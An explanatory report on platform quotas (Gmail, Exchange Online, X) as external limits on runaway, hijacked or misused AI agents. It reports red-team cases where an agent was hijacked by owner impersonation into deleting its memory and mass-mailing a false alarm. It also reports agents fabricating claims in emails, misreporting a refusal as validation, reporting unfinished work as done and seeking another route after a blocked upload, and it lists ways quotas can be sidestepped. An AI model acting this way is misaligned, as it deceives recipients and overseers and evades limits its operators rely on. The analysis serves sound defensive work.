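# Platform action quotas as external bounds on the impact of AI agents

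## What platform quotas count and the maximum they imply

A platform quota is a limit that a service sets and enforces on how many actions an account may take, how many recipients it may reach, or how much money it may spend in a given period. An email provider may limit messages per day, a social network may limit posts per hour, and a payment network may block a card once its spending reaches a set amount. Platforms introduced quotas to stop spam and fraud and to keep their servers from overloading. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools for actions such as sending mail or making payments. Quotas now limit agents too, because agents work through ordinary accounts.

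Most safeguards on an agent depend on the model behaving well or on a person watching it, but a quota depends on neither. A mail provider that allows 100 messages a day will refuse the 101st whether the agent has misread its instructions, has fallen under a stranger's control, or is doing what a dishonest owner wants. A quota therefore implies a maximum number of actions that the agent can take on that account. How large this maximum is, and how much harm the agent can do within it, depends on what the platform counts.

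### An agent that sends mail

Until August 2026, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude could search a user's connected Gmail account and draft replies, but it could not send anything. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) reported on 19 August that it now could. According to Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, the user still has to ask for a reply, but Claude can then send it without the user having seen it. At launch, Anthropic offered sending only on paid plans, and Claude asked for approval before each message by default.

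The default has since changed. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, outside Auto mode Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards a message, unless the owner of a company plan has allowed members to skip the question. In Auto mode, Claude can go ahead without asking unless an automated check flags the message as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". Users originally had to choose Auto mode, but an update of 22 October to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

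Claude's autonomous email sending in Gmail seems to have harmed nobody so far. *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes the feature as a hazard and reports no actual incident.

It is doubtful how good a brake the approval of each message ever was. The figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt asked them to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and after 50 or more earlier prompts only about 5% of the time. The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they concern shell commands. A person may well read a letter to a client with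 more care: the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code put before them. But approval has one effect that does not depend on anybody's attention. It holds the agent to the speed at which a person clicks. Without it the agent works at its own speed, and the next limit in its way is the one to which Anthropic's help page gives a single line: "Rate limits apply per Google's API quotas." (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

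### Quotas and budgets

An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and holds the accounts it uses. The operator controls the agent's approval settings and any budget it gives the agent, such as "at most 20 emails a day". Such a budget looks like a platform quota because both are a number per day, but the operator can change the budget, while the platform controls the quota.

In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, storage and a command line, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. One researcher took the owner's display name, opened a new private channel with an agent called Ash, and got it to delete the files that held its memory, its tool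 settings and its description of itself. If the owner had written a daily email limit into one of those files, it would have been deleted too, whereas a limit on the mail provider's servers would have remained in place.

One advantage of a budget is that the operator can fit it to the task. Someone who wants an agent to answer a dozen suppliers can allow a dozen messages to a dozen addresses. The provider can't do this because its quota has to leave room for the busiest honest customer in the same class of account, so the quota will usually be far higher than any one task needs. Where both limits exist, the agent can do only what the smaller one allows.

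How well a quota limits the harm an agent can do depends partly on why the platform set it. A draft web standard on rate limits, on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), mentions avoiding overload, sharing computing resources fairly, and other policies such as monetisation. Platforms also set quotas to prevent abuse. *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, an engineering account by Desgats from the network company Cloudflare, discusses attackers who guess passwords on login pages or flood a site with requests. A limit that prevents overload can still be very generous. Ten requests a second, the stock example in the IETF draft, comes to 864,000 a day. A limit meant to sell a more expensive plan rises when the customer pays. Only the limits against spam and fraud have much to do with the damage an account can cause, and their designers had human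 abusers in mind.

### Three ways for an agent to go wrong

An erring agent makes mistakes on a legitimate task. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop. The researchers revised the instruction for several days and eventually restricted the agent to unread mail.

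A hijacked agent is one that an outsider steers. In a later test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher again impersonated Ash's owner, told the agent about an invented emergency in which a named man was threatening people, and instructed it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking the researcher what was going on.

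A misused agent does what its operator wants, and the operator intends harm, such as sending fraudulent invoices. Nobody has to trick the agent, and the operator doesn't want to stop it. The model may refuse. When a researcher asked an agent named Ash to forge the sender's address on an email, it declined, and it kept declining when she called the request an experiment and a harmless exercise. But she was an outsider who could ask only one agent, and an operator can switch to another model after a refusal.

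### The parts of a quota

*RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a standards draft on how a server announces its limits to a program, uses terms that carry over to most platforms. The May 2026 version defines a quota as an allocation of capacity, measured in quota units, that a client may consume within a time window. A server can maintain separate quotas for separate clients or resources, and it can apply several quotas to the same request.

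The maximum a quota implies depends on the unit it counts. Polli and colleagues provide for quotas on requests, bytes and simultaneous requests, while the platforms on which agents act count messages, recipients, posts, follows or money. Suppose a provider allows 100 units a day and one message can go to 50 people. If the provider counts messages, the account can reach 5,000 people a day. If it counts recipients, two such messages use up the quota. If it counts only different recipients, an agent stuck in a reply loop could write to the same person all day and use only one unit.

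The counting key is what the platform counts against, such as an account, a card, an organisation or a person. Polli and colleagues call it a partition key and say servers can divide their capacity per user, per application, per resource or by some combination of these. Cloudflare's system, as Desgats describes it, counts by internet address. This works well for a login page under attack but poorly for agents, since many agents may share an address and one agent may change its address. In the Gmail case, Claude sends from the user's own account, so a limit that counts by account covers the person and the agent together. If the agent uses up the day's allowance, the user can't send email from that account until the next day either.

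Platforms often combine a short window with a long one. In one example from the draft, a server allows 100 requests per minute and 1,000 per day. The per-minute limit alone would allow 144,000 requests a day, and the daily limit alone would let an agent use all 1,000 in the first few seconds. The short window limits speed and the long one limits the total, which matters far more for an agent that nobody is watching.

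Many quotas also depend on a trust tier, which rises with the account's age, payments or record. An agent that has worked well for a year may have raised its account's quota a great deal, and anyone who hijacks the agent can use the larger quota immediately.

When a client reaches its quota, a web server usually refuses the request with the status code 429 and can add how long the client should wait before trying again. In the draft by Polli and colleagues, the server can also return a separate notice of abnormal usage when a pattern of requests suggests unintended or malicious behaviour. A refused action does not happen, and it leaves a trace that an operator can use as an alarm. Some systems instead delay the excess actions and carry them out when the quota allows. This is worse in one respect, because queued messages may still go out after someone has switched the agent off. The harshest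 response is to suspend the account, which ends the run on that account and also stops its legitimate work. Ash also tried to publish its false warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but failed because Moltbook had temporarily suspended its account for a reason unrelated to the experiment.

Polli and colleagues note that servers need not announce their quotas, may change them between requests, and may refuse a client that has stayed within the limit. A maximum derived from a quota therefore assumes that the platform enforces the quota and does not raise it without notice.

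### Windows that reset and windows that roll

A platform with a quota of 100 actions a day may reset its count to zero at a fixed time, such as midnight, or it may use a rolling window, which always covers the last 24 hours.

If an agent that sends 6 emails a minute malfunctions at 23:40, under a quota of 100 emails a day that resets at midnight, it will have sent 100 by 23:57, and the provider will refuse any more until midnight. The agent can then send another 100 by 00:17. It will have sent 200 emails in 37 minutes, even though the provider enforced the quota correctly.

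A rolling window prevents the agent from sending two full quotas, or 200 messages, back to back. The provider stores the time of every message and, when a new one comes in, counts those from the last 24 hours. At midnight, all 100 messages are still less than half an hour old, so the agent has to wait until 23:40 the next evening, when the oldest one drops out of the window.

The programming school Scrimba measured the effect with a limit of 100 requests. A burst across the reset got 200 requests through a fixed window, but only 100 through a rolling log of timestamps. Attackers can time their bursts this way because they can easily find the reset by watching for it. Services still use fixed windows because they need less storage. A fixed window stores one integer and one timestamp per client, while a log stores an entry for every request.

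As a compromise, Cloudflare keeps two counters, for the current period and the previous one, and weights the previous count by the share of that period that a rolling window would still cover. In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. On 400 million real requests from 270,000 sources, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003%, and the three sources it wrongly allowed were less than 15% over the limit.

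Those figures describe ordinary traffic. The formula assumes that the earlier requests were spread evenly over their period, so a client can exceed the limit by bunching them at the end. Someone who sends 100 emails just before midnight can send about four more each hour through the following day as the weight of the old count shrinks, for a total of nearly 200 in little more than 24 hours. The formula does prevent a sudden double burst at the boundary. In Scrimba's test, a counter of this kind let through 101 requests, while the fixed window had let through 200.

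Desgats also describes the leaky bucket, a counter that goes up by one with each request and drains at a steady rate. If the bucket holds B requests and drains at rate d, a client can make at most B + d·t requests in time t, because it can fill the bucket at once but can then make requests only as fast as the bucket drains.

### The maximum

Let Q be the quota, W the length of a rolling window, r the speed at which the agent acts when nothing holds it back, and t the time from the moment it goes wrong until someone stops it. On one account the number of actions N then satisfies

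N ≤ min(r·t, Q·⌈t/W⌉)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. The first term is the agent's own speed: it cannot do more than r actions per unit of time for t units. For the second, cut the time t into stretches of length W, the last of them perhaps shorter. No stretch can contain more than Q actions, because that is what a rolling quota means, and there are ⌈t/W⌉ stretches. Whichever term is smaller is the limit. A fast agent can actually reach the second term by spending its whole quota as soon as each window opens, so the formula is not overly cautious.

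If several quotas apply to the same account, each gives its own second term, and the smallest is used. If the counter resets at a fixed time, ⌈t/W⌉ becomes ⌈t/W⌉ + 1. For example, a 60-hour period can overlap four calendar days, although ⌈60/24⌉ is 3.

The invented agent from before, with 100 actions a day and 6 a minute, gives these maxima:

| Stopped after | No quota | Rolling window | Reset at a fixed time |
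|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 hour | 360 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 hours | 3,600 | 100 | 200 |
| 60 hours | 21,600 | 300 | 400 |
| 1 week | 60,480 | 700 | 800 |

If somebody stops the agent after 10 minutes, it has made 60 actions, the same number it would have made without a quota. If it goes wrong on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, about 60 hours later, the rolling quota has held it to 300 actions instead of 21,600, a reduction by a factor of 72. The quota starts to limit the agent after Q/r minutes, here 100/6, or about 17. Until then, the total depends only on how quickly someone stops the agent, but afterwards it stays at 100 whether the operator notices after one hour or ten.

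So a quota protects against inattention, which is becoming more common. Anthropic presents Auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours on large tasks, and one of its customers, the robotics company Nuro, runs research agents overnight. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for about an hour before they ended the exchange themselves. In the same series of tests, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background processes with no stopping condition and reported the job done. An hour is well past the 17-minute mark, and a forgotten background process can run for weeks.

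The time an agent takes to reach the quota also depends on its sending rate r. An agent that sends one message every ten minutes needs almost 17 hours to use up the same quota, so the limit is practically irrelevant during a working day. An agent that sends 100 messages a minute reaches it after one minute, before any person could react.

### From actions to harm

A number of actions is not yet an amount of harm. To get from one to the other, take each platform on which the agent can act, multiply the number of accounts it can use there by the maximum number of actions per account and by the harm that the worst permitted action could do, and add up the products:

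total harm ≤ Σ (accounts × actions per account × largest harm per action) + whatever no quota counts

This worst-case ceiling will usually be far too high because it counts every action as the most damaging one the platform permits. If each of 300 superfluous replies wastes a minute of its recipient's time, the weekend's damage is five hours. But the mail quota doesn't limit what a message contains, and a single message with a company's customer list attached could do more harm than the other 299 combined. For such an action, the ceiling is too high to be of any use to the operator.

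Actions that no quota counts are easy to overlook. The tools that Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists for Claude include sending, replying and forwarding, but also reading whole threads, marking messages as spam and creating filters. A limit on sent mail doesn't cover the last three. A filter also keeps sorting new messages after the agent has stopped, so t doesn't limit its effect either. Nor does a limit on sent mail cover actions on other services. Anthropic reports a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked it. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the failed upload had nothing to do with quotas, but an agent refused by a quota is in much the same position, because one way of doing its task no longer works and there may be others.

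### Where each case presses on the bound

An erring agent is dangerous because of r·t: it repeats the same small mistake at machine speed until someone looks, though each repetition usually does modest harm. Quotas work best in this case, because they replace r·t with Q per window and nobody is trying to get around them. Refusals can also shorten t. An operator who has asked for an alert at the first refusal learns within 17 minutes that an agent expected to send ten emails has tried to send 101. This does not hold for an agent that responds to a refusal by looking for another route.

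Whoever controls a hijacked agent will look for the most harmful thing the account can still do, which raises the harm per action. The hijacker also has reason to finish before anybody notices, which keeps t short and may keep the agent under its quota. Ash's false alarm went to everyone on its contact list and had its effect within minutes. The session log records at least 52 agents contacted. Those messages would have fitted within a quota of 100 a day, and it was the recipients' questions that alerted people to the problem. A quota would have mattered a good deal if the hijacker had wanted the agent to send thousands of messages, but this attack only needed one defamatory message to reach the right fifty people.

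An operator who misuses an agent can get around a quota by using more accounts. The quota bounds a single account as well against misuse as against error, but t lasts until the platform acts, because no well-meaning operator will step in. The operator can keep the agent just below every threshold for months, and at 100 actions a day one account can take 3,000 actions in 30 days without a refusal. Ten accounts under the invented quota allow 3,000 actions in the same 60 hours, and a hundred allow 30,000, more than the single unrestricted agent would have taken. With many accounts, the size of Q matters less than how hard it is to open another account and how soon the platform notices that the accounts belong together.

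## Limits on sending email and direct messages

Google and Microsoft both publish limits on how much an account may send through the mail services they host for organisations. Google counts messages as well as recipients, while Microsoft counts recipients and, since 2025, has also counted their total across each customer's organisation. An unattended agent sending six emails a minute, each to one person, would use up Google's daily quota in less than six hours but would never reach Microsoft's.

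### What a Google account can send

Google limits each account in Workspace, its office suite for organisations, to 2,000 messages in any rolling 24-hour period. In the same period, an account can send to 10,000 recipients in total, at most 3,000 of them outside the organisation. Google counts a person again for every message, so five messages to the same ten people count as 50 recipients. A separate quota counts each address only once and allows 3,000 different recipients in the period, at most 2,000 of them external.

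Which quota an agent reaches first depends on how it addresses its mail. If it writes to one new external address at a time, it reaches the daily limits on messages and external recipients together, at 2,000. If it is stuck in a reply loop with a single customer, the message quota ends the loop after 2,000 replies. An agent reaches the external recipient limit fastest by putting many people on each message. The Gmail API allows 500 recipients per message, so four messages, each to 500 different strangers, use up the day's external recipients and only 0.2% of the message quota.

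Mail sent from an alias or by a colleague with delegated access to the mailbox counts toward the same total, so an agent can't get around the limit by changing the sender's name. Once the account reaches a limit, it can't send for up to 24 hours, though it can still receive mail and use Google's other services. Automatic forwarding is a larger gap, because Google allows 10,000 automatically forwarded messages a day on top of the 2,000-message sending limit, and up to 40 forwarding filters. An agent able to create such a filter could copy a company's incoming mail to an outside address without using any of the sending quota.

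Workspace also sets lower limits for trial accounts, which can send 500 messages a day to at most 500 different external addresses. Google raises the limits only after the organisation has switched to a paid subscription and paid at least $100 in total, and the increase can take up to 75 days after that. A spammer therefore has to pay, and may have to wait, before getting the larger quota. Trial users who reach the limit can still share documents with outsiders, but the outsiders no longer get an email about it, so sharing notifications can't be used to get around the limit.

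Free Gmail accounts have lower limits. According to Google's *Limits for sending and receiving emails*, a user may see an error after sending more than 500 emails in a day or addressing more than 500 recipients in one email, and can usually send again within 1 to 24 hours. Google suggests that these users put their recipients in a Google Group and write to the group's address. The advice would help only if Gmail counted the group as fewer recipients than it has members, so one email can probably reach more than 500 people.

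Free Gmail has two other limits that are fairly well suited to runaway agents. Google may stop an account after many of its emails fail because the addresses don't exist. It also refuses further mail to anyone who is receiving it too fast. Because Google counts this second limit per recipient, it works even when the flood comes from several accounts.

### One quota for a whole organisation

According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Microsoft Exchange Online Limits*, a mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, can send to 10,000 recipients in 24 hours, at no more than 30 messages a minute. Each message can have up to 1,000 recipients unless an administrator changes that number. Because the per-minute limit counts messages rather than recipients, a mailbox sending at the maximum rate can use up its daily quota in 20 seconds with ten messages to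 1,000 recipients each.

In February 2025 Microsoft announced a further quota on external recipients, with the customer organisation (in Microsoft's language, the tenant) as the counting key. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025), the daily maximum for an organisation with L paid email licences is

external recipients per day = 500 × L^0.7 + 9,500

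With one licence, L^0.7 is 1, so the quota is 500 + 9,500 = 10,000 recipients a day. With 100 licences, L^0.7 is about 25.1, so the quota is 12,559 + 9,500 = 22,059. The second licence adds 312 recipients a day, and each further licence adds less than the one before because the exponent is below 1.

This limit blocks one easy form of account multiplication. Ten mailboxes with 10,000 recipients each would come to 100,000 a day, but an organisation with ten licences can reach only 12,006 people outside it. However, every organisation gets the fixed 9,500, so someone who founded ten organisations with one licence each would have a combined quota of 100,000. Microsoft knew about such senders. According to Practical 365's *After March 31, 2025, Exchange Online Meters Outbound Email to External Recipients*, the quota is meant to stop people from setting up an organisation just to send spam.

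Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), an August notice to administrators preserved by an independent archive, lowers the limits for new organisations. An organisation less than 31 days old gets 10% of the quota in the formula, and one between 31 and 60 days old gets 25%. The limit for trial organisations falls from 5,000 external recipients a day to 500. Microsoft began the rollout in mid-September and expects to finish by the end of November, so some organisations may keep the old limits until then. The April 2026 revision of its public post still gives the trial limit as 5,000.

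| Paid licences | First month | Second month | Afterwards | Afterwards, per licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,201 | 3,002 | 12,006 | 1,201 |
| 100 | 2,206 | 5,515 | 22,059 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 7,245 | 18,112 | 72,446 | 72 |

An organisation with one licence can now reach about 105,000 external recipients in its first 60 days (30 days at 1,000 a day and 30 at 2,500), down from 600,000 under the old rule. The change cuts the reach of spammers who discard organisations after two months by more than four fifths, but it does not reduce the reach of those who let organisations age before using them.

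Organisations that never register their own domain have a much tighter limit. Microsoft gives every customer a default address ending in onmicrosoft.com, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Tenants Need Vanity Domains to Send External Email* (2025) reported that an entire organisation can send mail from it to only 100 external recipients in 24 hours. Microsoft's new formula also lowers universities' limits considerably, because free education licences now count for less. An organisation with 10,000 free licences and no purchased ones can email about 17,400 external recipients a day, compared with about 325,000 for one with 10,000 purchased licences.

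When users share a quota, one agent can use up everyone's allowance. In a company with 100 licences, three runaway mailboxes can stop all outgoing mail until the count for the last 24 hours falls below the limit. In a company of ten people in its first month, a single mailbox can do this by emailing 1,201 recipients.

The operator may also learn late that an agent has reached the limit. When Microsoft blocks an agent's message, the bounce message goes to the mailbox that the agent itself handles. When the quota launched, Microsoft had no alert for administrators, though it planned one at 80% of the limit. Administrators can look up the current count in a report or with a command.

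Under Microsoft's quota for an organisation, a thousand messages to one outsider count as 1,000, and so does one message to a distribution list with 1,000 outside members. Sending to a group, as Google recommends to users of free Gmail, would therefore not get around the quota. Automatic out-of-office replies don't count, and neither do the notifications that SharePoint, Teams and other Microsoft applications send by email. An agent can thus still cause an email to go out after the quota has run out by sharing a file with an outsider through SharePoint. Mail to colleagues counts only against the limit of 10,000 recipients per mailbox, not against the organisation's quota.

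### The mailbox limit that Microsoft gave up

In *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024), Microsoft also announced a plan to limit each mailbox to 2,000 external recipients in a rolling 24 hours, within the existing limit of 10,000. A mailbox that wrote to 1,000 external recipients at six in the morning and another 1,000 at eight would have had to wait until six the next morning to write to more, though it could still have written to colleagues. Microsoft first planned to introduce the limit in January 2025, then in October 2025. In June 2025 it postponed the start again, to April 2026 for new and trial organisations and October 2026 for existing ones. On 6 January 2026 it cancelled the limit.

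Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) says the limit would have caused customers "significant operational challenges", mainly because Microsoft's own bulk mail services could do so little. *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, cites Microsoft data indicating that few mailboxes would have exceeded 2,000 recipients, but some of those sent messages on which a business depended. Microsoft's replacement cost extra and took many steps and some scripting to set up when the writer last tried it in 2024, whereas an Outlook user can write to a distribution list in seconds.

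One reader described a firm that sends renewal notices to about 38,000 customers once a year, over five days. That is 7,600 a day, which is within the 10,000 that Microsoft allows a mailbox but almost four times the planned limit of 2,000, under which the mailing would have taken 19 days. Another reader, from a local government, needed to write to large numbers of residents and found that commercial mailing services accept only mail that people have subscribed to and can unsubscribe from. The busiest legitimate customer in these examples needed the higher limit for only one week a year, but that limit applied all year and to every mailbox.

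The cancellation removed the only Microsoft limit that would have stopped an agent sending email at a steady, moderately fast rate. An agent that sends six emails a minute, each to one outsider, sends 8,640 in a day. That is below 10,000, so neither the mailbox quota nor an established organisation's quota would stop it, even over a month. The 2,000 limit would have stopped it after 5.6 hours. Microsoft still wants to curb spam and promises "smarter, more adaptive approaches" instead, but it is unclear how these would treat an agent's mail.

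### How much mail agents have sent

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents a computer each, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. Each agent has its own Google Workspace account. Tekofsky reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that within two weeks four Claude agents attempted about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained factual errors or fabrications. That is about 21 emails a day in total, or 1% of Google's daily limit for a single Workspace account, and about five a day from each account.

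The errors got worse as the agents went on. One agent had built a tool for checking benefits eligibility, and the agents wrote to charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported to the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Tens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1, which had received a refusal itself and had a note of it in its memory, was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. In the mailing to games journalists, Tekofsky found that most of the agents began to make things up after only about five to ten emails. A quota that stopped them at that point would be too low for any office to use.

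The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. A limit on failed deliveries, like the one Google describes for free Gmail, works much better against this kind of error than a limit on emails sent. An honest user seldom writes to 200 addresses that don't exist, so the threshold can be low. Tekofsky doesn't mention Google stopping any of the accounts.

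Emails to real addresses did more damage, though there were fewer of them. On Christmas Day 2025 the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent a long thank-you letter to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, whose address it had found in a public code repository. Pike was furious and said so publicly. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the sequence from the project's logs. The agent clicked through the ordinary Gmail page, lost its place several times, and sent three such letters to well-known programmers in 29 minutes. At that pace it would send about 100 in 24 hours, a twentieth of its quota.

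Sage responded by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first thought it would be better to switch off their Workspace accounts, but then realized that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. Its old quota would then no longer apply, and its usage under the new provider's quota would start at zero.

Other agents work faster. One agent sent six emails within a minute to the blogger behind AI Weirdness. It may have emailed other people in the same minute, so six is a minimum. At six emails a minute, it would reach the daily limit of 500 emails for a free Gmail account in 83 minutes and the limit of 2,000 for a Workspace account in 5.6 hours. The table shows how long various senders would take to reach the published daily limits if they worked around the clock from an established account and wrote only to external recipients.

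| Sending pattern | Google Workspace | Microsoft mailbox | Microsoft mailbox with the cancelled limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email every 15 minutes | never | never | never |
| 6 a minute, one recipient each | 5.6 hours | never | 5.6 hours |
| 30 a minute, one recipient each | 67 minutes | 5.6 hours | 67 minutes |
| 6 a minute, 500 new recipients each | 40 seconds | about 3 minutes | 40 seconds |

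At six emails a minute over a 60-hour weekend, the agent would send at most 6,000 from Workspace, or three full quotas. From a Microsoft mailbox it would send 21,600, the same number as with no quota. These figures assume that the provider does nothing but enforce the quota, which is pessimistic because both companies also act against accounts they suspect of spam.

### Direct messages

Private messages on phones and in chat programs reach people faster than email, and the published limits are patchier. At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs errands such as clearing an inbox or booking a table. He gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts, according to *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting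 risks of agents*, a Bloomberg story published in The Star. The story doesn't mention any limit on Apple's side that cut the burst short.

Email quotas would hardly have done better. Five hundred messages are a quarter of Workspace's daily allowance, and because most of them went to two people, they would barely have counted toward a limit on the number of different recipients. The problem was that they all went to the same few people. Gmail's receiving limit addresses this problem, because it refuses further mail to anyone who is receiving too much. Microsoft mailboxes also have a receiving limit, but the University of Pittsburgh's page on Exchange Online lists it as 3,600 messages an hour, ten times the rate of the agent that wrote to AI Weirdness.

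Chat services for business customers restrict new senders much as email services do. Microsoft has blocked trial organisations from chatting with outsiders in Teams, its workplace chat program. Since mid-September 2026, it has also limited external Teams messages from organisations that use only their default domain (Microsoft, 2026). Messages among colleagues are exempt, so an agent that goes wrong inside a company's own chat is not subject to these limits. On X, a social network, the cap on direct messages belongs with the caps on posts and follows.

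### What a hijacker takes over

Microsoft's September 2026 cuts to sending limits have made established mailboxes more valuable to anyone who steals one or steers the agent that uses it. Before the cuts, a criminal could set up an organisation with one paid licence and email 10,000 external recipients a day, as many as from any stolen Microsoft mailbox. A new organisation now starts at 1,000, or 100 if it has no domain of its own, while a mailbox in an organisation more than 60 days old can still reach up to 10,000. At Google, a hijacked established account can send 2,000 messages a day, compared with 500 for a trial account, and the hijacker avoids the $100 in payments and the wait of up to 75 days needed to get the higher limit.

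The hijacker also gets the owner's correspondence and address book, and the recipients see a sender they know. No quota measures any of this.

Some organisations try to limit sending from accounts that are easy to steal. According to the University of Idaho's *What are the service limits with Exchange Online?*, accounts without multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) may have a very restrictive sending limit, so that a thief can't use them for mass email. This helps against stolen passwords but not against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, because the agent has already logged in with every required factor.

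Mail agents can easily receive such instructions. Kasimir Schulz, of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Bloomberg that OpenClaw combines three risks: access to private data, the ability to communicate with the outside, and exposure to content from people nobody has vetted. Any agent that reads and sends mail fits his description, because the inbox is private data and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. A sending quota limits how often the agent can write to outsiders but does not change the other two risks. Michael Freeman, of the security company Armis, said that attackers had breached some of its customers through OpenClaw, but he gave no details, so it is unknown whether email was involved or how much the attackers sent. Ash's false alarm, which Shapira and colleagues staged, would have used about a fortieth of a day's quota on Workspace.

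When a hijacker goes over the limit, Microsoft stops the mailbox from sending and adds it to a list of restricted accounts, as described in Microsoft's *Remove blocked users from the Restricted entities page*. The user's next email comes back with an error, and Microsoft advises anyone who gets it to check first whether somebody has taken over the account. The mailbox still receives mail, which is of little use to a human thief but lets the attacker's next message reach a hijacked agent, which may be able to act on it with tools other than email.

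Microsoft can restrict a mailbox that is within its sending limits if its activity resembles spam, according to a May 2025 answer from a contributor on Microsoft's support forum. The contributor said that Microsoft's systems continuously monitor how much a mailbox sends, how often, and to how varied a set of people. This is only a forum answer, and it gives no thresholds or error rates. If it is right, a burst from a mailbox that normally sends 20 emails a day should stand out well before 10,000. A burst would be harder to notice from an agent that routinely sends hundreds of similar emails to strangers.

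### Sending more, legitimately

Organisations that need to send more than their quota can use a bulk mail service. For external mail, Microsoft directs them to Azure Communication Services, which charges a fee and doesn't count the messages against the organisation's quota. Another Microsoft product, High Volume Email, now serves only internal mail. From June 2026 it costs $42 per million recipients (Microsoft, 2026), or 42 cents for a message to 10,000 colleagues, which is too little to deter excessive sending.

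Other conditions take the quota's place. One is consent, as the reader from the local government had found. Commercial mailing services want recipients who have signed up and can unsubscribe. Another is how recipients react. Google publishes separate guidelines for email senders and may permanently bar an account that sends spam. The complaint rate, which is the share of recipients who mark a message as spam, comes closer to measuring harm than any message count because it separates a newsletter that 50,000 people want from one that annoys them. It works poorly for the small volumes that agents have sent so far. If an agent sends 30 emails, a single complaint puts the rate over 3%, but the rate is zero if that recipient just deletes the email.

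Several commenters on Microsoft's cancelled limit thought automated mail should never have been in ordinary mailboxes. One recommended sending it from a separate domain with its own sending service and using Exchange Online only for mail between people. This is sensible advice for agents, because an agent that writes from its own subdomain can't use up employees' quota or rely on the reputation of an employee's address, and an administrator can shut the subdomain down without stopping the rest of the company's mail. However, the operator has to choose this setup, and connecting an agent to an existing mailbox takes much less work.

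The effort of setting up a bulk service, which put off many of Microsoft's customers, may be a weaker obstacle to agents than to people. An agent that writes code can produce the scripts in a few minutes if it has an administrator's rights and a way to pay. Bulk services also do not keep out everyone with bad intentions. One reader commenting on Microsoft's announcement of the cancellation complained that spammers were sending phishing emails through Azure Communication Services, from a Microsoft domain, and that Microsoft was doing nothing to stop them.

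## Caps on social media posts, replies and follows

In May 2026, X (formerly Twitter) cut the daily limit for accounts without a paid checkmark from 2,400 posts to 50 posts and 200 replies. An agent that posts six times a minute would reach the new post limit in about eight minutes, compared with 6.7 hours for the old one.

### What X counts

X allows every account 500 direct messages and 400 new follows a day, and it counts actions from all devices and programs together. An agent that publishes 50 posts from its owner's account in the morning therefore leaves the owner no posts for the rest of the day.

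X splits its daily post quota into half-hourly limits but doesn't publish their size. If the old quota had been split evenly, it would have allowed 50 posts per half-hour. An agent posting six times a minute would have reached that limit after about eight minutes, and an operator with an alert on refusals could have stepped in then. X probably doesn't split the new quota evenly, because that would allow only about one post per half-hour, and someone commenting on a football match may write several in a few minutes.

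If X uses a rolling window, an unattended agent at this speed could publish 7,200 posts over a 60-hour weekend under the old rule, but only 750 posts and replies under the new one. If X's day resets at a fixed time, the maximum under the new rule is 1,000. X may also temporarily lower the limits when traffic is heavy.

The limit on follows has a second part that doesn't reset each day. An account that follows 400 others a day reaches 5,000 on the 13th day. After that, it may need more followers before it can follow anyone else, according to a ratio that X calculates separately for each account (X, 2019). An agent that follows strangers for a month would therefore stop at about 5,000 instead of 12,000, unless enough people follow it back. It can make room by unfollowing some accounts. X prohibits following and unfollowing large numbers of people to gain followers, but it can enforce that only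 if it notices the pattern.

In January 2021 Twitter allowed 1,000 direct messages a day, twice today's number. The limit on follows was also once 1,000 a day. Twitter lowered it to hinder spammers who follow and unfollow people in bulk, according to Search Engine Journal's *Twitter Fights Spammers by Limiting the Number of Accounts Users Can Follow*.

### Server load, spam and subscriptions

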